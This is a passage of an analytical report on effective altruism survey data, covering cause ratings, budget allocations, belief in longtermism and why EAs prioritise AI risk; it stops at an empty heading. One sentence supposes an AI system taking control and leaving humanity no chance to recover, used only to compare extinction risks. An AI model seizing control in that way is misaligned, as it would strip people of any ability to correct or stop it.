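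The reports disagree about when the other causes peaked. Ballan describes a broad peak around 2020, followed by a decline in the priority given to climate change, mental health, nuclear security and cause prioritization research. Elsey and Moss found that nuclear security and biosecurity rose sharply between 2020 and 2022, and suggested Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, where the full-scale invasion began in 2022, as possible reasons. Both reports show AI rising throughout.

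The 2024 survey appears to be the latest, so the trend data do not include what EAs have concluded from the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. A reader of Ballan's summary asked why there had been no survey in 2025. Lack of money may be part of the reason. Manifund's fundraising page, *2024 version of the EA Survey*, shows that the 2024 survey had only half its budget when the organisers appealed for donations.

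### Why AI might have risen

A rise in AI risk's rating is good evidence that respondents now want more effort put into reducing it, but it doesn't show whether they now care more about future generations or fear AI more.

The ratings of other causes give a little evidence about why EAs rated AI higher. If EAs had come to value the far future more, they would probably have rated other existential risks higher too. This is roughly what happened between 2020 and 2022, when the ratings of AI, biosecurity and nuclear security all rose. Elsey and Moss thought the change might be due to events, or to the movement having begun to promote existential risks as a group.

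Between 2022 and 2024, though, AI rose while biosecurity and nuclear security fell. News about AI explains this better than a general turn towards the future does, since publicly available AI systems improved greatly in those two years. People could have reacted to this news whether or not they already cared about the far future.

Some evidence also suggests that EAs would change causes without changing their values. Rethink Priorities ran a supplementary survey between December 2023 and January 2024 that asked what had drawn people to EA. Most said that the movement's principles had influenced them more than its causes. 57.2% thought it at least probable that they would have joined even if EA had largely ignored the causes that interested them at the time, while 31.5% thought it more likely that they would not have. Someone who joined for the principles could switch from malaria to AI because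 of new evidence and feel that they were still acting on the same principles.

### Highest ratings in 2022

Averages don't show how many people favour one group of causes over another. Elsey and Moss therefore identified which causes each respondent rated highest in 2022, even if that rating was a 4 rather than a 5.

They classed AI, biosecurity, nuclear security, other existential risks and other longtermist work as longtermist causes, and global poverty, mental health and other neartermist work as neartermist causes. They put animal welfare, climate change, cause prioritization and movement building in neither group.

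Longtermist causes had a clear lead on this count, with 37.6% of respondents giving their highest rating only to a longtermist cause and 21% only to a neartermist one. Another 26% gave it to at least one cause of each kind, and about 16% to neither.

Highly engaged respondents favored longtermist causes much more than others did. Among the highly engaged, 47% put only a longtermist cause at the top and 13% put only a neartermist one there. Among less engaged respondents, 26% put only a longtermist cause at the top and 31% only a neartermist one.

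The overall lead therefore depends on who filled in the survey. Highly engaged people made up 55% of the 2022 sample but only about 36% of the community, on the 2019 estimate. Weighting the two groups to match the community gives about 33% for longtermist causes only and 25% for neartermist causes only, which reduces the lead from 17 percentage points to about 9. This correction is rough because the estimate of the community's size was uncertain and three years old.

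The classification also gives longtermist causes an advantage, because they had five chances to receive a person's highest rating and neartermist causes had only three. Someone who was equally worried about everything would count as "both". Someone particularly interested in pandemics, say, would find a matching cause in the longtermist group, but neither group had one for someone particularly interested in animals.

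A commenter on the results objected that the measure of engagement depends heavily on activities such as working at an EA organisation or attending conferences, so someone who gives a large part of their salary to malaria charities can be classed as less engaged. Moss agreed that engagement is not the same as commitment or impact, but pointed out that people who had taken Giving What We Can's pledge also favoured longtermist causes more than other respondents did. This would be surprising if the pattern came only from counting jobs and conferences, because Giving What We Can historically focused on global poverty.

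### Dividing up the money

Rethink Priorities has twice asked EAs to divide a fixed budget among causes. This forces respondents to prioritize, whereas on a rating scale they can give every cause a 5.

About 600 people took the supplementary survey of 2023, though not all of them answered every question. They divided EA's resources as follows, on average:

| Cause | Average share |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | 29.7% |
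| AI risk | 23.2% |
| Farmed animal welfare | 18.7% |
| Existential risks other than AI | 16.0% |
| Wild animal welfare | 5.1% |
| Other causes | 7.3% |

Global health was further ahead here than in the ratings. About half of respondents would have given it the largest or joint-largest share, compared with 37% for AI (both are estimates from a statistical model). But AI and other existential risks together received 39.2%, while the two kinds of animal welfare received 23.8%, about the same as AI alone.

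Compared with an estimate of the movement's actual spending in 2019, these EAs wanted less of the budget to go to global health and more to AI and farmed animals. The comparison is loose because the two sets of figures are four years apart.

In 2024 the survey used broader categories. Ballan reports that respondents gave 35.0% to longtermist causes, 36.6% to near-term causes that help people, 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals, and 10.0% to anything else. These numbers add up to 105.9% because the analysts averaged each category over only the people who filled it in. If someone left "other" blank when they meant zero, their answer wasn't counted and the average came out too high.

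Most of the excess may well be in "other". If the remaining figures are correct, the true average for "other" would have to be about 4% for the total to be 100%. Scaling all the figures down in proportion would instead give 33.1% for longtermist causes and 34.6% for near-term human ones. Either way, the two are within two percentage points of each other, so the error doesn't affect the main result.

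Responses differed by engagement much as they had in 2022. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human ones, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. Judging from the overall averages, about 57% of the people who did this task were highly engaged. If highly engaged people make up only 36% of the community, the community-wide averages would be about 40% for near-term human causes and 33% for longtermist ones.

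The change from 39.2% in the 2023 task to 35.0% in the 2024 task does not show that support for longtermist causes fell, because the samples and categories differed. The 2023 task had a category for AI, which anyone worried about AI could use whatever their reasons. The 2024 task instead had "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". Someone who wants AI safety research in order to protect people alive today could reasonably have put their money in that category, in near-term causes that help people, or in both.

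### What EA leaders would fund

In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed leaders and senior staff of EA organisations about the same question. It sent a questionnaire to 56 people invited to its Leaders Forum, and 33 answered. On average they wanted 54% of EA's resources to go to long-term causes over the next five years, 24% to near-term causes (people and animals together) and 20% to building the movement and researching priorities.

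The organisers of the EA Leaders Forum never presented the leaders surveyed as typical EAs. In the discussion of *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities*, one organiser said that the event "did skew longtermist". Critics complained that a small group was setting priorities that most of the community didn't share.

*New data suggests the leaders priorities represent the core*, an analysis from 80,000 Hours, found that the leaders' priorities were close to those of the most involved EAs. Of the about 450 respondents to the 2019 EA Survey who gave themselves the highest engagement score, 48% named a longtermist cause as the top one, 28% a meta cause and 24% a near-term one. Among people with a middling score, the most common choices were global poverty (29.8%) and climate change (19.5%).

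The match is less impressive than it looks because the leaders were dividing a budget, while the EA Survey respondents were naming their top cause. A group in which everyone favours AI might still want to spend half its money on other things. The comparison could also be circular, according to the analysis, because people who don't prioritize longtermist causes may find it harder to get a job at an EA organisation and so to count as highly engaged. Regular users of the EA Forum gave similar answers, which somewhat eases this concern, but people who disliked the movement's priorities may have stopped visiting the Forum.

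The most recent leaders' survey with published results appears to be the one Rethink Priorities ran at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a similar event. Its 25 respondents gave 45.2% of the money to longtermist causes, 23.8% to near-term causes that help animals and 22.6% to near-term causes that help people. When they divided the money among narrower causes, AI received 26.8%, global health 15.7% and farmed animal welfare 14.7%.

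Leaders seem to have moved towards near-term causes since 2019. Long-term causes received about 70% of the 2019 total, excluding movement building and priorities research, and 49% of the equivalent total in 2024. AI's share was about the same in both years, while global health and farmed animals each gained around five percentage points and most other causes lost some.

The groups were so small that a change in who was invited could account for all of this. The organisers chose the 2024 attendees partly for their role in decisions about EA's branding and funding. Individual answers for longtermist causes ranged from about 25% to 80%. Still, both groups of leaders allocated a larger share to longtermist causes than the wider community did in 2024.

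The same 25 people also answered questions about how to present AI safety. They agreed strongly that the field should include many more people who aren't interested in EA, and that most outreach about AI should avoid presenting EA ideas or assuming an EA framework. They were split on whether to promote AI safety more than other EA ideas, leaning slightly against. Leaders who would spend almost half of EA's resources on longtermist causes were therefore content for the public to hear about AI without hearing about longtermism. However, the questions were about EA ideas in general, and some leaders may have been thinking less of longtermism than of the movement's reputation after FTX.

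## How many effective altruists endorse longtermism, and has support fallen?

In late 2022, 46% of EA Survey respondents endorsed a strong form of longtermism, agreeing that the far future is the most important consideration in doing good, while 37% disagreed. Two years later, average agreement was slightly lower. Rethink Priorities has asked the question only in those two surveys, and Nanda, Alexander and Zabel had already argued for a new pitch by the time of the first. The results therefore show that belief in longtermism mostly held up after 2022, but not whether it had changed before then.

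### The long-term-future item

Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey* that 46% of respondents in 2022 agreed that, for anyone trying to do good, what matters most is how our actions affect the very long-term future. Another 37% disagreed, which leaves 17% who did neither. This was one of eight statements about ideas that Rethink Priorities added to the 2022 survey. Respondents rated each on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

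The average answer was close to neutral, but relatively few respondents chose the midpoint. More people somewhat agreed, and more somewhat disagreed, so the answers had two peaks.

The statement is almost a paraphrase of MacAskill's original definition of longtermism. He coined the word, but by November 2021 he had replaced that definition with the weaker one, as he explains in *‘Longtermism’*. Rethink Priorities was therefore asking about a view he no longer called longtermism.

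MacAskill preferred the weaker definition partly because he thought most people would find it attractive, whereas even supporters of the stronger view find that view unintuitive. He compared it to environmentalism, which holds that protecting the environment is important. Many environmentalists would deny that the environment is the most important consideration in doing good. Similarly, an EA who splits their donations equally between preventing pandemics for the sake of future generations and malaria nets, because they find the case for each about equally strong, would fit the weaker definition but should disagree with the survey item. Moss has made the same point about his own question, which he thinks many clear longtermists could reject.

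The 46% is therefore best read as the minimum share of respondents who endorse longtermism. None of the other seven statements covered the weaker view, so some of the remaining 54% may hold it too.

Agreeing with the survey item doesn't quite amount to endorsing strong longtermism either. Greaves and MacAskill restrict their claim to the most important decisions people face today, while the item has no such limit. MacAskill also noticed a flaw in his original definition. Long-run effects might account for most of the value of our actions even when short-run effects account for most of the difference in value between one action and another. Suppose a donor thinks two charities would do equal good for the far future, but one would save twice as many lives this year. The donor can agree that the far future matters most and still choose between them by counting this year's lives.

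Discomfort with low-probability, high-impact interventions explains only part of why 37% disagreed with the long-term-future item. Only 19% of respondents said they were uncomfortable supporting such interventions, so even if all of them rejected the item, about half of those who rejected it did not report this discomfort.

Doubt about whether anyone can influence the far future may explain more of the disagreement than a lack of concern for future generations does. In the discussion of the results, Moss mentioned unpublished research that found this pattern among the general public. If EAs are similar, many of those who disagreed with the item may care about future people as much as the longtermists do.

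Men, younger people and the highly engaged were more likely to agree. Since the survey over-represents the highly engaged, 46% is probably too high for the community as a whole. For example, if agreement were 20 percentage points higher among highly engaged EAs than among other EAs, the same reweighting used for the cause ratings would lower the estimate to about 42%.

### A fall of a tenth of a point

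Rethink Priorities included the same eight statements again in the survey it launched in December 2024. According to Ballan, average agreement with them changed little. The average for the long-term-future statement fell by about 0.1 on the five-point scale, and the answers still had two peaks.

The average would fall by 0.1 if one respondent in ten moved down a single step, for example from "somewhat agree" to the midpoint, or if one in forty went from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and nobody else moved. Larger movements in opposite directions could also produce the same fall, for example if 30% of respondents moved down a step and 20% moved up one.

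The effect on the share who agree depends on which respondents changed their answers. Agreement would drop from 46% to 36% if a tenth of all respondents went from "somewhat agree" to the midpoint, but would stay at 46% if the same number went from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree".

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. If about as many people answered this item as rated causes (3,000 in 2022 and 1,850 in 2024), and the standard deviation was about 1.3 points, random variation would rarely change the average by more than 0.08. But the EA Survey isn't a random sample, and a small change in who responded could easily have lowered the average this much. Lower engagement among respondents probably didn't cause the fall, because highly engaged people seem to have made up slightly more of the sample in 2024 than in 2022.

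AI risk rose in the cause ratings over the same two years. Wider belief in strong longtermism can't have caused that rise, since belief was flat or falling.

A second statement was that most of the expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings. In 2022, 27% of respondents agreed and 43% disagreed. At least 19% of respondents must therefore have agreed with the long-term-future statement but not with this one.

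Between 2022 and 2024, agreement with the digital-minds statement rose by about 0.1, while agreement with the long-term-future item fell by the same amount. If EAs had been turning away from speculative ideas about the future in general, both should have fallen. But the rise may have little to do with longtermism. Respondents also became slightly more willing to believe that ants are sentient, so they may have become more open to unfamiliar minds. Two years of talking to chatbots may also have made them more open to digital minds in particular. Many respondents still firmly opposed the digital-minds statement in 2024, when answers peaked at "strongly disagree" and again at the midpoint.

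### No measurement from before 2022

The main weakness of these data is that they start too late to show whether longtermist belief fell as the public explanation changed. That would require a measurement from 2020 or 2021, when the EA Survey had no such item. Agreement could have fallen from 60% in 2020 to 46% by the end of 2022, or it could equally have risen from 35% as EA organisations promoted longtermism and MacAskill's book came out. The long-term future was the most popular option in a 2019 question, at 40.8%, but this can't fill the gap because the option also covered reducing catastrophic risk for any reason.

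The first measurement, from the 2022 survey, also combines answers given before and after the movement's best-known longtermist donor was disgraced. According to Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, the survey opened before the FTX crisis and closed on 1 January 2023, with 3,567 completed responses.

Simply comparing early answers with late ones would be misleading, because highly engaged EAs tend to respond first. When Rethink Priorities studied satisfaction with the community, it dealt with this problem by tracking each level of engagement separately, and found that satisfaction fell at every level. The same analysis of the long-term-future item would be the closest thing to a baseline from before the collapse, though it would still start months after people first argued for a new pitch.

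Some evidence suggests that FTX's collapse damaged trust in EA organisations more than belief in EA's principles. In December 2022, 1,312 people answered extra questions about FTX. Of these, 58% said the crisis had given them concerns about organisations such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy, while 25% had new concerns about EA's principles or philosophy and 66% said they had none. Thirty-eight per cent said they were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public. A year later, Rethink Priorities surveyed 398 EAs, and 31% said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas.

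One would expect this pattern if people changed what they said more than what they believed. It is only indirect evidence about longtermism, because the questions were about EA as a whole, and the most disillusioned people may have left without filling in a survey. Respondents who rated longtermist causes higher also reported fewer concerns of every kind. So if the crisis drove people away, the survey two years later might have found a higher proportion of longtermists among those who stayed, even if nobody had converted to longtermism.

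### Are EAs lukewarm about longtermism, or divided?

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, published in 2024, seemed to show that EAs were much less enthusiastic about longtermism. The company, which does alignment research alongside other work, had surveyed about 250 EAs and, separately, about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited participants through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related forum, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents to the EA survey had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

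About 30% of the EAs had a positive view of the movement's overall shift towards longtermist causes, and about 35% did not. About 25% thought longtermist causes should be EA's primary focus, while 45% disagreed. Respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, although most thought AI risk was at least somewhat promising.

AE Studio then asked the same people to predict what the EA community thought. They expected over 40% of the community to agree with each of the two statements about longtermist causes. They also expected the community to rate the promise of AI risk at 4.43 out of 5 on average, but their own average rating was 3.84.

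One explanation is that EAs overestimate how longtermist their colleagues are. AE Studio pointed out that the predictions matched large funders' spending better than they matched respondents' own views, so people may have inferred the community's opinions from its grants. This would fit Nanda's suspicion that many EAs were deferring to a consensus that didn't exist.

The predictions may also have been roughly right about the community, and the sample may have been unusual. The survey was for EAs not involved in technical alignment research, since alignment researchers had their own questionnaire. This excluded many of the people most likely to favour work on AI risk, but respondents were predicting the views of the whole community, which includes them. Cameron Berg of AE Studio acknowledged that the predictions were closer to Rethink Priorities' 2020 findings than the sample's actual answers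 were.

Berg originally headed these results with the claim that EAs have "lukewarm" views about longtermism. Moss objected in the comments that, on his figures, the community was divided rather than lukewarm, with highly engaged EAs favouring longtermist causes and less engaged EAs favouring global poverty.

Berg replied that nearly all his respondents were highly engaged, so differences in engagement couldn't explain his findings. Moss answered with results from more than 500 people working at EA organisations and 800 doing direct work on a cause. Both groups rated AI risk and biosecurity highest. If active involvement explained Berg's findings, these people should have preferred global health and animal welfare, as Berg's respondents did.

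Part of the dispute was about the word "promising". Moss asked how much priority each cause should get, while Berg asked how promising it was, and a respondent could call every cause very promising. Moss added that the word might suggest something young and undeveloped, which could raise ratings of animal welfare but would hardly favour global health, one of EA's oldest causes.

Berg also cited Rethink Priorities' own survey on dissatisfaction with EA. Among people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 22% named the choice of causes as a very important reason and 16% named too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. Some complained that EA neglected animals and global health, the two causes Berg's sample had rated highly. Moss replied that this last finding came from only 38 people, of whom eight mentioned animals and four global poverty. He agreed that a sizeable minority thought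 the movement had gone too far towards AI and longtermism, but didn't think this showed that the whole community was unenthusiastic about them.

Moss then separated three questions that the argument had run together:

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do EAs believe in longtermism? | Long-term-future item, 2022 | 46% agree, 37% disagree, with two peaks |
| Do they want effort to go to longtermist causes? | Cause ratings, 2022 | 38% give only a longtermist cause their highest rating; 21% only a neartermist one |
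| Do they welcome EA's shift towards those causes? | AE Studio, 2024 | About 30% agree, 35% disagree, with one peak |

An EA can answer each question differently. A longtermist might be neutral about the shift because they think members should decide the movement's direction, or might dislike how leaders carried it out. Someone who would give most of the money to AI safety might still not want EA to have a "primary focus", because they value a movement open to any cause.

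"Lukewarm" and "divided" can therefore both be accurate if they describe answers to different questions. Berg said he would have written "divided" if his results had shown two peaks, but the answers on the shift were spread around the middle with a slight lean towards disagreement. Rethink Priorities did find two peaks when it asked about belief.

Moss has better evidence on which causes EAs prefer, because his samples were much larger and included alignment researchers. Berg's survey is more useful on the shift. It shows that many active EAs outside technical alignment had reservations about the movement's direction in 2024, but without an earlier survey for comparison, we can't tell whether those reservations were growing.

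Berg later changed the heading on the EA Forum to say that EAs are not collectively aligned about longtermism. The heading on LessWrong still has the word "lukewarm".

### What voters in a 2025 poll thought about strong longtermism

In September 2025, the EA Newsletter asked readers to vote on whether "far-future effects are the most important determinant of what we ought to do". The wording comes from Greaves and MacAskill, and is stricter than the survey item in one respect. Someone who thinks the far future matters most for doing good, but also that we have duties to our families or must never break certain rules, could accept the survey item and reject the newsletter's statement.

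The organiser warned that many longtermists would not accept the statement, and guessed that MacAskill would be only about 10% of the way from neutral to full agreement.

The poll can't be used to estimate how many EAs hold the view. Only about 60 self-selected people voted, and their votes were public, so anyone worried about the reactions of employers or funders had a reason to abstain or adjust their answer. Voters could also read one another's arguments before deciding. Among eight commenters whose exact votes were displayed, four were on each side, but one of those shown as agreeing had written that they had to put themselves down as disagreeing.

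The comments are more informative than the votes. Most objectors said that nobody can predict the far future well enough, and hardly anyone said that future people matter less. One objector pointed out that investment firms employ thousands of analysts to forecast share prices over short periods, yet barely beat the average investor. This pattern of objections fits what Moss reported about the general public. It also suggests that some people who reject strong longtermism could change their minds if they thought a particular action would reliably help.

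Another voter compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward later. If the reward is big enough, even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest seems to justify handing over the wallet. The voter couldn't say exactly what was wrong with the argument, but wouldn't give up the wallet. A supporter of strong longtermism replied that the probabilities involved in reducing existential risk are much larger, more like those that lead people to wear seat belts.

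The longest exchange was about whether the effects of our actions fade. One voter thought that effects after 100 years are negligible, and cited a model based on how forecasts lose accuracy over time. In its central version, a benefit predicted for 561 years from now should get 10% of its full weight, and one predicted for 6,168 years from now should get 1%. Another commenter objected that some effects last, because carbon dioxide emitted today will stay in the air for tens of thousands of years. The voter replied that what matters is whether emitting an extra kilogram today would still leave an extra kilogram in the air in 1,000 years, given everything that people may do in the meantime.

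The model gives less support to the 100-year limit than it might seem to, because its discount grows slowly. The weight on a benefit t years away is about 62 ÷ (62 + t). If a project is expected to produce one unit of benefit every year for a million years, the first century is worth about 60 units after discounting and the rest about 540, so 90% of the value comes after the first hundred years. To make the far future negligible, a sceptic has to argue either that the discount should be steeper or that hardly any project has effects that last so long. The voter argued for a steeper discount, on the grounds that an action can probably change the world much more in ten years than in ten million.

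People who voted in favour mostly appealed to the size of the future. Some also thought the present unusually important, because the risk of extinction may be high now and much lower later if humanity survives. If so, a longtermist needs to predict little beyond the next few decades. A sceptic asked one of these supporters whether they would take an action that would almost certainly make the near future worse and only probably make the far future better. The supporter said they would in some cases.

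One voter used "longtermism" in a weaker sense, to mean leaving the next generation as many choices as possible, which they thought was not very different from sustainability.

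## Do people who put AI risk first do so for the sake of the far future?

Some do, but many probably don't. In 2024, about 70% of EA Survey respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority. If about 46% still agreed that the far future matters most, as the nearly unchanged average response suggests, then at least 24% of respondents gave AI risk that rating without agreeing. That is about a third of those who prioritized AI risk, and the share is higher unless everyone who agreed about the far future also prioritized AI risk.

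Some of that third may hold a weaker form of longtermism, and the calculation doesn't show why people put AI risk first. Rethink Priorities has also measured how closely belief in longtermism correlates with cause ratings.

### How Rethink Priorities grouped the causes

The labels "longtermist" and "neartermist" come from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that go together. The analyst calculates how strongly the ratings of each pair of causes correlate (the 2020 survey listed twelve causes), then looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for most of those correlations. For example, if people who rate nuclear security above average also tend to rate biosecurity above average, both ratings may reflect a single underlying attitude. The calculation doesn't identify that attitude, so the analyst chooses a name for each factor by looking at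 the causes grouped under it.

Rethink Priorities found three factors in the 2020 ratings: longtermist, neartermist and "meta". But "broad longtermism", which meant longtermist work other than reducing existential risks, was only very weakly connected to the longtermist factor. This suggests that the longtermist causes are linked mainly by being existential risks, which people can worry about for several reasons.

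Animal welfare didn't fit well either. In the discussion of AE Studio's survey, Moss noted that ratings of animal welfare were about as strongly associated with ratings of biosecurity as with those of global poverty. Climate change did group with the neartermist causes, but Elsey and Moss left it out of both groups in one analysis because some people might see it as a longtermist cause.

To measure which group a respondent prefers, Elsey and Moss calculated a difference score in *EA Survey*. They averaged each person's ratings of AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, then subtracted the average of that person's ratings of global poverty and mental health. Since ratings run from 1 to 5, the score can range from −4 to +4. Three invented respondents show how it works:

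| Respondent | AI | Bio-security | Nuclear security | Other existential risks | Global poverty | Mental health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI above all | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Fairly worried about every existential risk | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | +1 |
| Puts global poverty first | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | +1 |

The person who puts AI first has the lowest score of the three. The person who puts poverty first scores as high as someone who rates every existential risk above poverty, because their low rating for mental health offsets their high rating for poverty. The score summarizes a large group's leanings reasonably well, but it doesn't measure how highly someone ranks AI.

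### How well longtermist belief predicts the score

Among respondents to the 2022 survey, the difference score had a correlation of 0.457 with agreement with the long-term-future item. The item therefore accounts for about 21% of the variance in scores (the correlation squared). Knowing how respondents answered it would reduce the typical error in guessing their scores by only about 11%.

Moss considers this a fairly strong correlation for social science, given that a single question and a set of cause ratings are both noisy measures. Noise does make correlations look weaker. If the question had a reliability of 0.7 and the cause-rating score 0.8, which are plausible but invented figures, the correlation without noise would be about 0.61. Belief would then account for 37% of the variance, so most of the differences in how people rate causes would still have some other explanation.

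One possible factor is how people feel about long odds. Moss found that comfort with supporting "low-probability, high-impact interventions" predicted the score about as well as the long-term-future item did. Those two items clustered with two others, one about being roughly risk-neutral and one about most future value coming from digital minds. When Elsey and Moss averaged all four, the correlation with the score rose to 0.55, accounting for 30% of the variance.

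These ideas overlap, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.47 between pairs of the four statements, so some of longtermism's predictive power may come from comfort with long odds. If comfort with long odds also correlates at about 0.457 with the score, adding the long-term-future item would account for only a further 8% to 14% of the variance. That may understate the full effect of longtermism, though, because believing that the future is enormous might be what makes someone willing to accept long odds.

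### Why AI and not pandemics or nuclear war?

People who agreed with the four statements tended to rate AI risk higher, and global poverty and climate change lower. But *EA Survey* shows a much weaker relationship between agreement and ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security. The 2024 results were similar. This is odd if the four causes share a longtermist motive, since human extinction would prevent the same number of future lives whether AI or a virus caused it.

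Longtermism might still explain the pattern. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill billions of people but leave enough survivors to rebuild, whereas an AI system that took control might leave humanity no chance to recover. As in Parfit's comparison, a strong longtermist would see a huge difference between these outcomes and could reasonably rank AI well above the other two risks.

The other explanation is that people judge the evidence for each risk differently. Pandemics and nuclear weapons have already killed many people, but the case that AI could cause extinction relies on arguments about systems that nobody had built when these surveys began. A person who distrusts such arguments might give biosecurity a high priority and AI a low one, regardless of how much they value future generations.

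One result from 2024 favours this second explanation. Respondents who gave AI a high priority were more likely to reject the idea that EAs should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. Longtermism is a view about what matters, so it doesn't imply much about whether to trust experts. But someone who thinks for themselves on unfamiliar questions would have found it easier to take AI risk seriously before most experts did.

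### Is the divide about evidence or time?

Moss thinks the divide between the two groups of causes is "more epistemic" than a matter of attitudes towards the long or near term. On this view, EAs who prefer malaria nets to AI safety mostly want stronger evidence that their help will work, and may care about future people as much as anyone.

The correlations alone don't establish this, because the long-term-future item predicted the score about as well as comfort with long odds did. But people can reject that item either because they care less about future people or because they doubt that anyone can help them, so it mixes concern for the future with comfort with long odds.

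Rethink Priorities separated these two reasons in a small pilot survey of the public. DM's *Longtermism summary* explains that the researchers used factor analysis to build two scales. The "presentism" scale had five statements, including one that we should care more about people alive today than about people who might be born in the future. The "pessimistic ability" scale had four, including one that trying to influence things thousands of years away would waste resources. Respondents also chose between policies in four pairs, such as more government spending on schools and hospitals or more on countering threats that might destroy humanity.

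Both scales helped to predict which policies people preferred, so attitudes towards time mattered among the public, as did doubts about whether anyone can affect the far future. However, the choices offered may have exaggerated the role of presentism. In the example above, the alternative to reducing threats to humanity was "helping people today", so a respondent who feared dying in such a catastrophe had to choose between two ways of helping people today.

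The pilot also can't show how many people hold person-affecting views. The researchers had tried to measure those views in an earlier project, but people found the questions very hard to understand.

On this evidence, Moss is probably right that the label "neartermist" misdescribes many people who put global poverty first. Testing his stronger claim, that evidence matters more than time, would require a survey that gave EAs both of the pilot's scales.

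### A dispute over the labels

The forum user JWS objected to the labels when the 2022 results came out, arguing that longtermism is a justification for choosing some causes over others, so no cause is longtermist in itself. Someone with a person-affecting view could prioritize preventing nuclear war because of past near misses. A longtermist might fund economic growth in poor countries because the gains compound over generations, or animal welfare because humanity could lock in its present treatment of animals. JWS feared that readers would skip the footnotes and draw conclusions about people's values that the numbers didn't support.

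Moss agreed that people support these causes for many reasons, and pointed out that his reports had said so. But he defended the labels because people who support one of these causes tend to support the others, and treating each cause separately would hide this. He also argued that EAs already use the two words this way, and that calling the causes "existential risk causes" would leave out broad longtermism. He cited the correlation of 0.457 as evidence that the division is related to people's abstract beliefs.

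JWS replied that an established usage can still be bad, and listed alternatives other writers had proposed. One of them, "Empirical EA vs Reason-driven EA", fits Moss's explanation better than his labels do. Moss said that ideally the terms wouldn't refer to people's reasons at all.

JWS has the stronger argument about individuals. A correlation of 0.457 implies that a group of people who favour these causes will include more longtermists than a group who don't, but it doesn't show that any one of them is a longtermist. JWS also suspected that many objections to longtermism are really objections to prioritizing AI. The weak correlations for biosecurity and nuclear security give this some support, because EAs who reject longtermist ideas seem to have few objections to those two causes.

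### Why count AI as longtermist at all?

In 2025 a reader of the 2024 results asked whether AI risk counted as a longtermist cause and, if so, why. The reader had the impression that most EAs who expect dangerous AI within ten years think the near-term danger is reason enough to worry.

Moss answered that the 2024 report hadn't put causes into either group. He also pointed out that the same year's survey had asked respondents to divide EA's resources among broad categories. Respondents who rated AI higher allocated almost twice as much to the longtermist category, and less to the near-term ones. If they supported AI safety for near-term reasons, perhaps they would have put its funding in a near-term category.

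Suppose Moss was comparing the 70% who gave AI one of the top two ratings with everyone else, and the first group gave exactly twice as much to the longtermist category. Since the overall average was 35%, the first group would have allocated about 41% and the rest about 21%. On these assumptions, even people who rated AI highly wanted, on average, most of the money to go elsewhere.

Moss's finding doesn't show that supporters of AI safety are longtermists, because the category's label also mentioned global catastrophic risks. A respondent who wanted to stop AI from killing people in the 2030s would more naturally have chosen it than "Near-term (human-focused)", which most EAs would associate with malaria nets and cash transfers. Supporters of AI safety would therefore have allocated more to the category that mentioned catastrophic risks even if they were thinking only of the next ten years.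 The finding does make it unlikely that many of them treated AI safety as near-term help for people.

An older result suggests that the label may not explain everything. In the 2019 forced choice, described in Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 85% of those who had given AI top priority chose the option that combined the long-term future with catastrophic risk, compared with 60% of those who had given nuclear security top priority and 55% for biosecurity. These shares should have been closer if everyone worried about a catastrophe had picked the option that mentioned catastrophes. The words "long term future" may have appealed particularly to people who prioritized AI, or put off some of the others. Some of the gap could also come from people who had given several causes top priority and then had to pick one.

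Moss's other evidence doesn't have this problem, because the long-term-future item doesn't mention catastrophes. People who agreed with that item rated AI higher in both 2022 and 2024.

### What independence would look like

"P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. In *How many people are neartermist and have high P(doom)?*, the forum user Sanjay (2023) noticed that people who worried about AI also tended to be longtermists, and found this suspicious. The ethical question of whether future people matter is separate from the technological question of whether AI will kill everyone. If EAs judged each on its merits, Sanjay argued, person-affecting views and discounting should be as common among people with a high P(doom) as among neartermists.

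The EA Survey gives some evidence on the related question of whether EAs who lean towards existential risks are also more longtermist. Its difference score, which measures that leaning, has a correlation of 0.457 with belief in longtermism. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 65% of people with above-average difference scores would also be more longtermist than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Roughly a third of those who lean towards existential risks would then be less longtermist than the average EA. These figures are approximate because answers to the long-term-future item had two peaks.

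However, Sanjay asked about P(doom), while the survey was about priorities, which *should* depend on longtermism to some extent. Two people who replied to Sanjay had similar estimates of the risk. One put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% to 5% over 30 years, was sympathetic to person-affecting views and did not work on AI safety. They valued a one-in-a-million cut in the risk at 8,000 lives and thought they could do as much good in other ways, but added that a longtermist with the same estimate would have enough reason to work on AI. The other put the risk at 2%, took longtermism seriously and thought that was enough to justify working on alignment.

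The far future seems to have been decisive for these two people. It would matter less to someone who put the risk at 30%, since the danger to people alive today could justify the same work. Among EAs who put AI first, then, those who reject longtermism should on average give higher estimates of the risk than those who accept it, because they need a bigger risk to reach the same conclusion. Testing this would require each person's risk estimate and their answer to the long-term-future item, but Rethink Priorities' reports on cause prioritization don't include such estimates.

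Research on the public shows that people can want to prevent extinction without a longtermist reason. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought that human extinction should be prevented, but most did not share Parfit's view that it would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that humanity barely survives.

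### Why belief in longtermism and concern about AI go together

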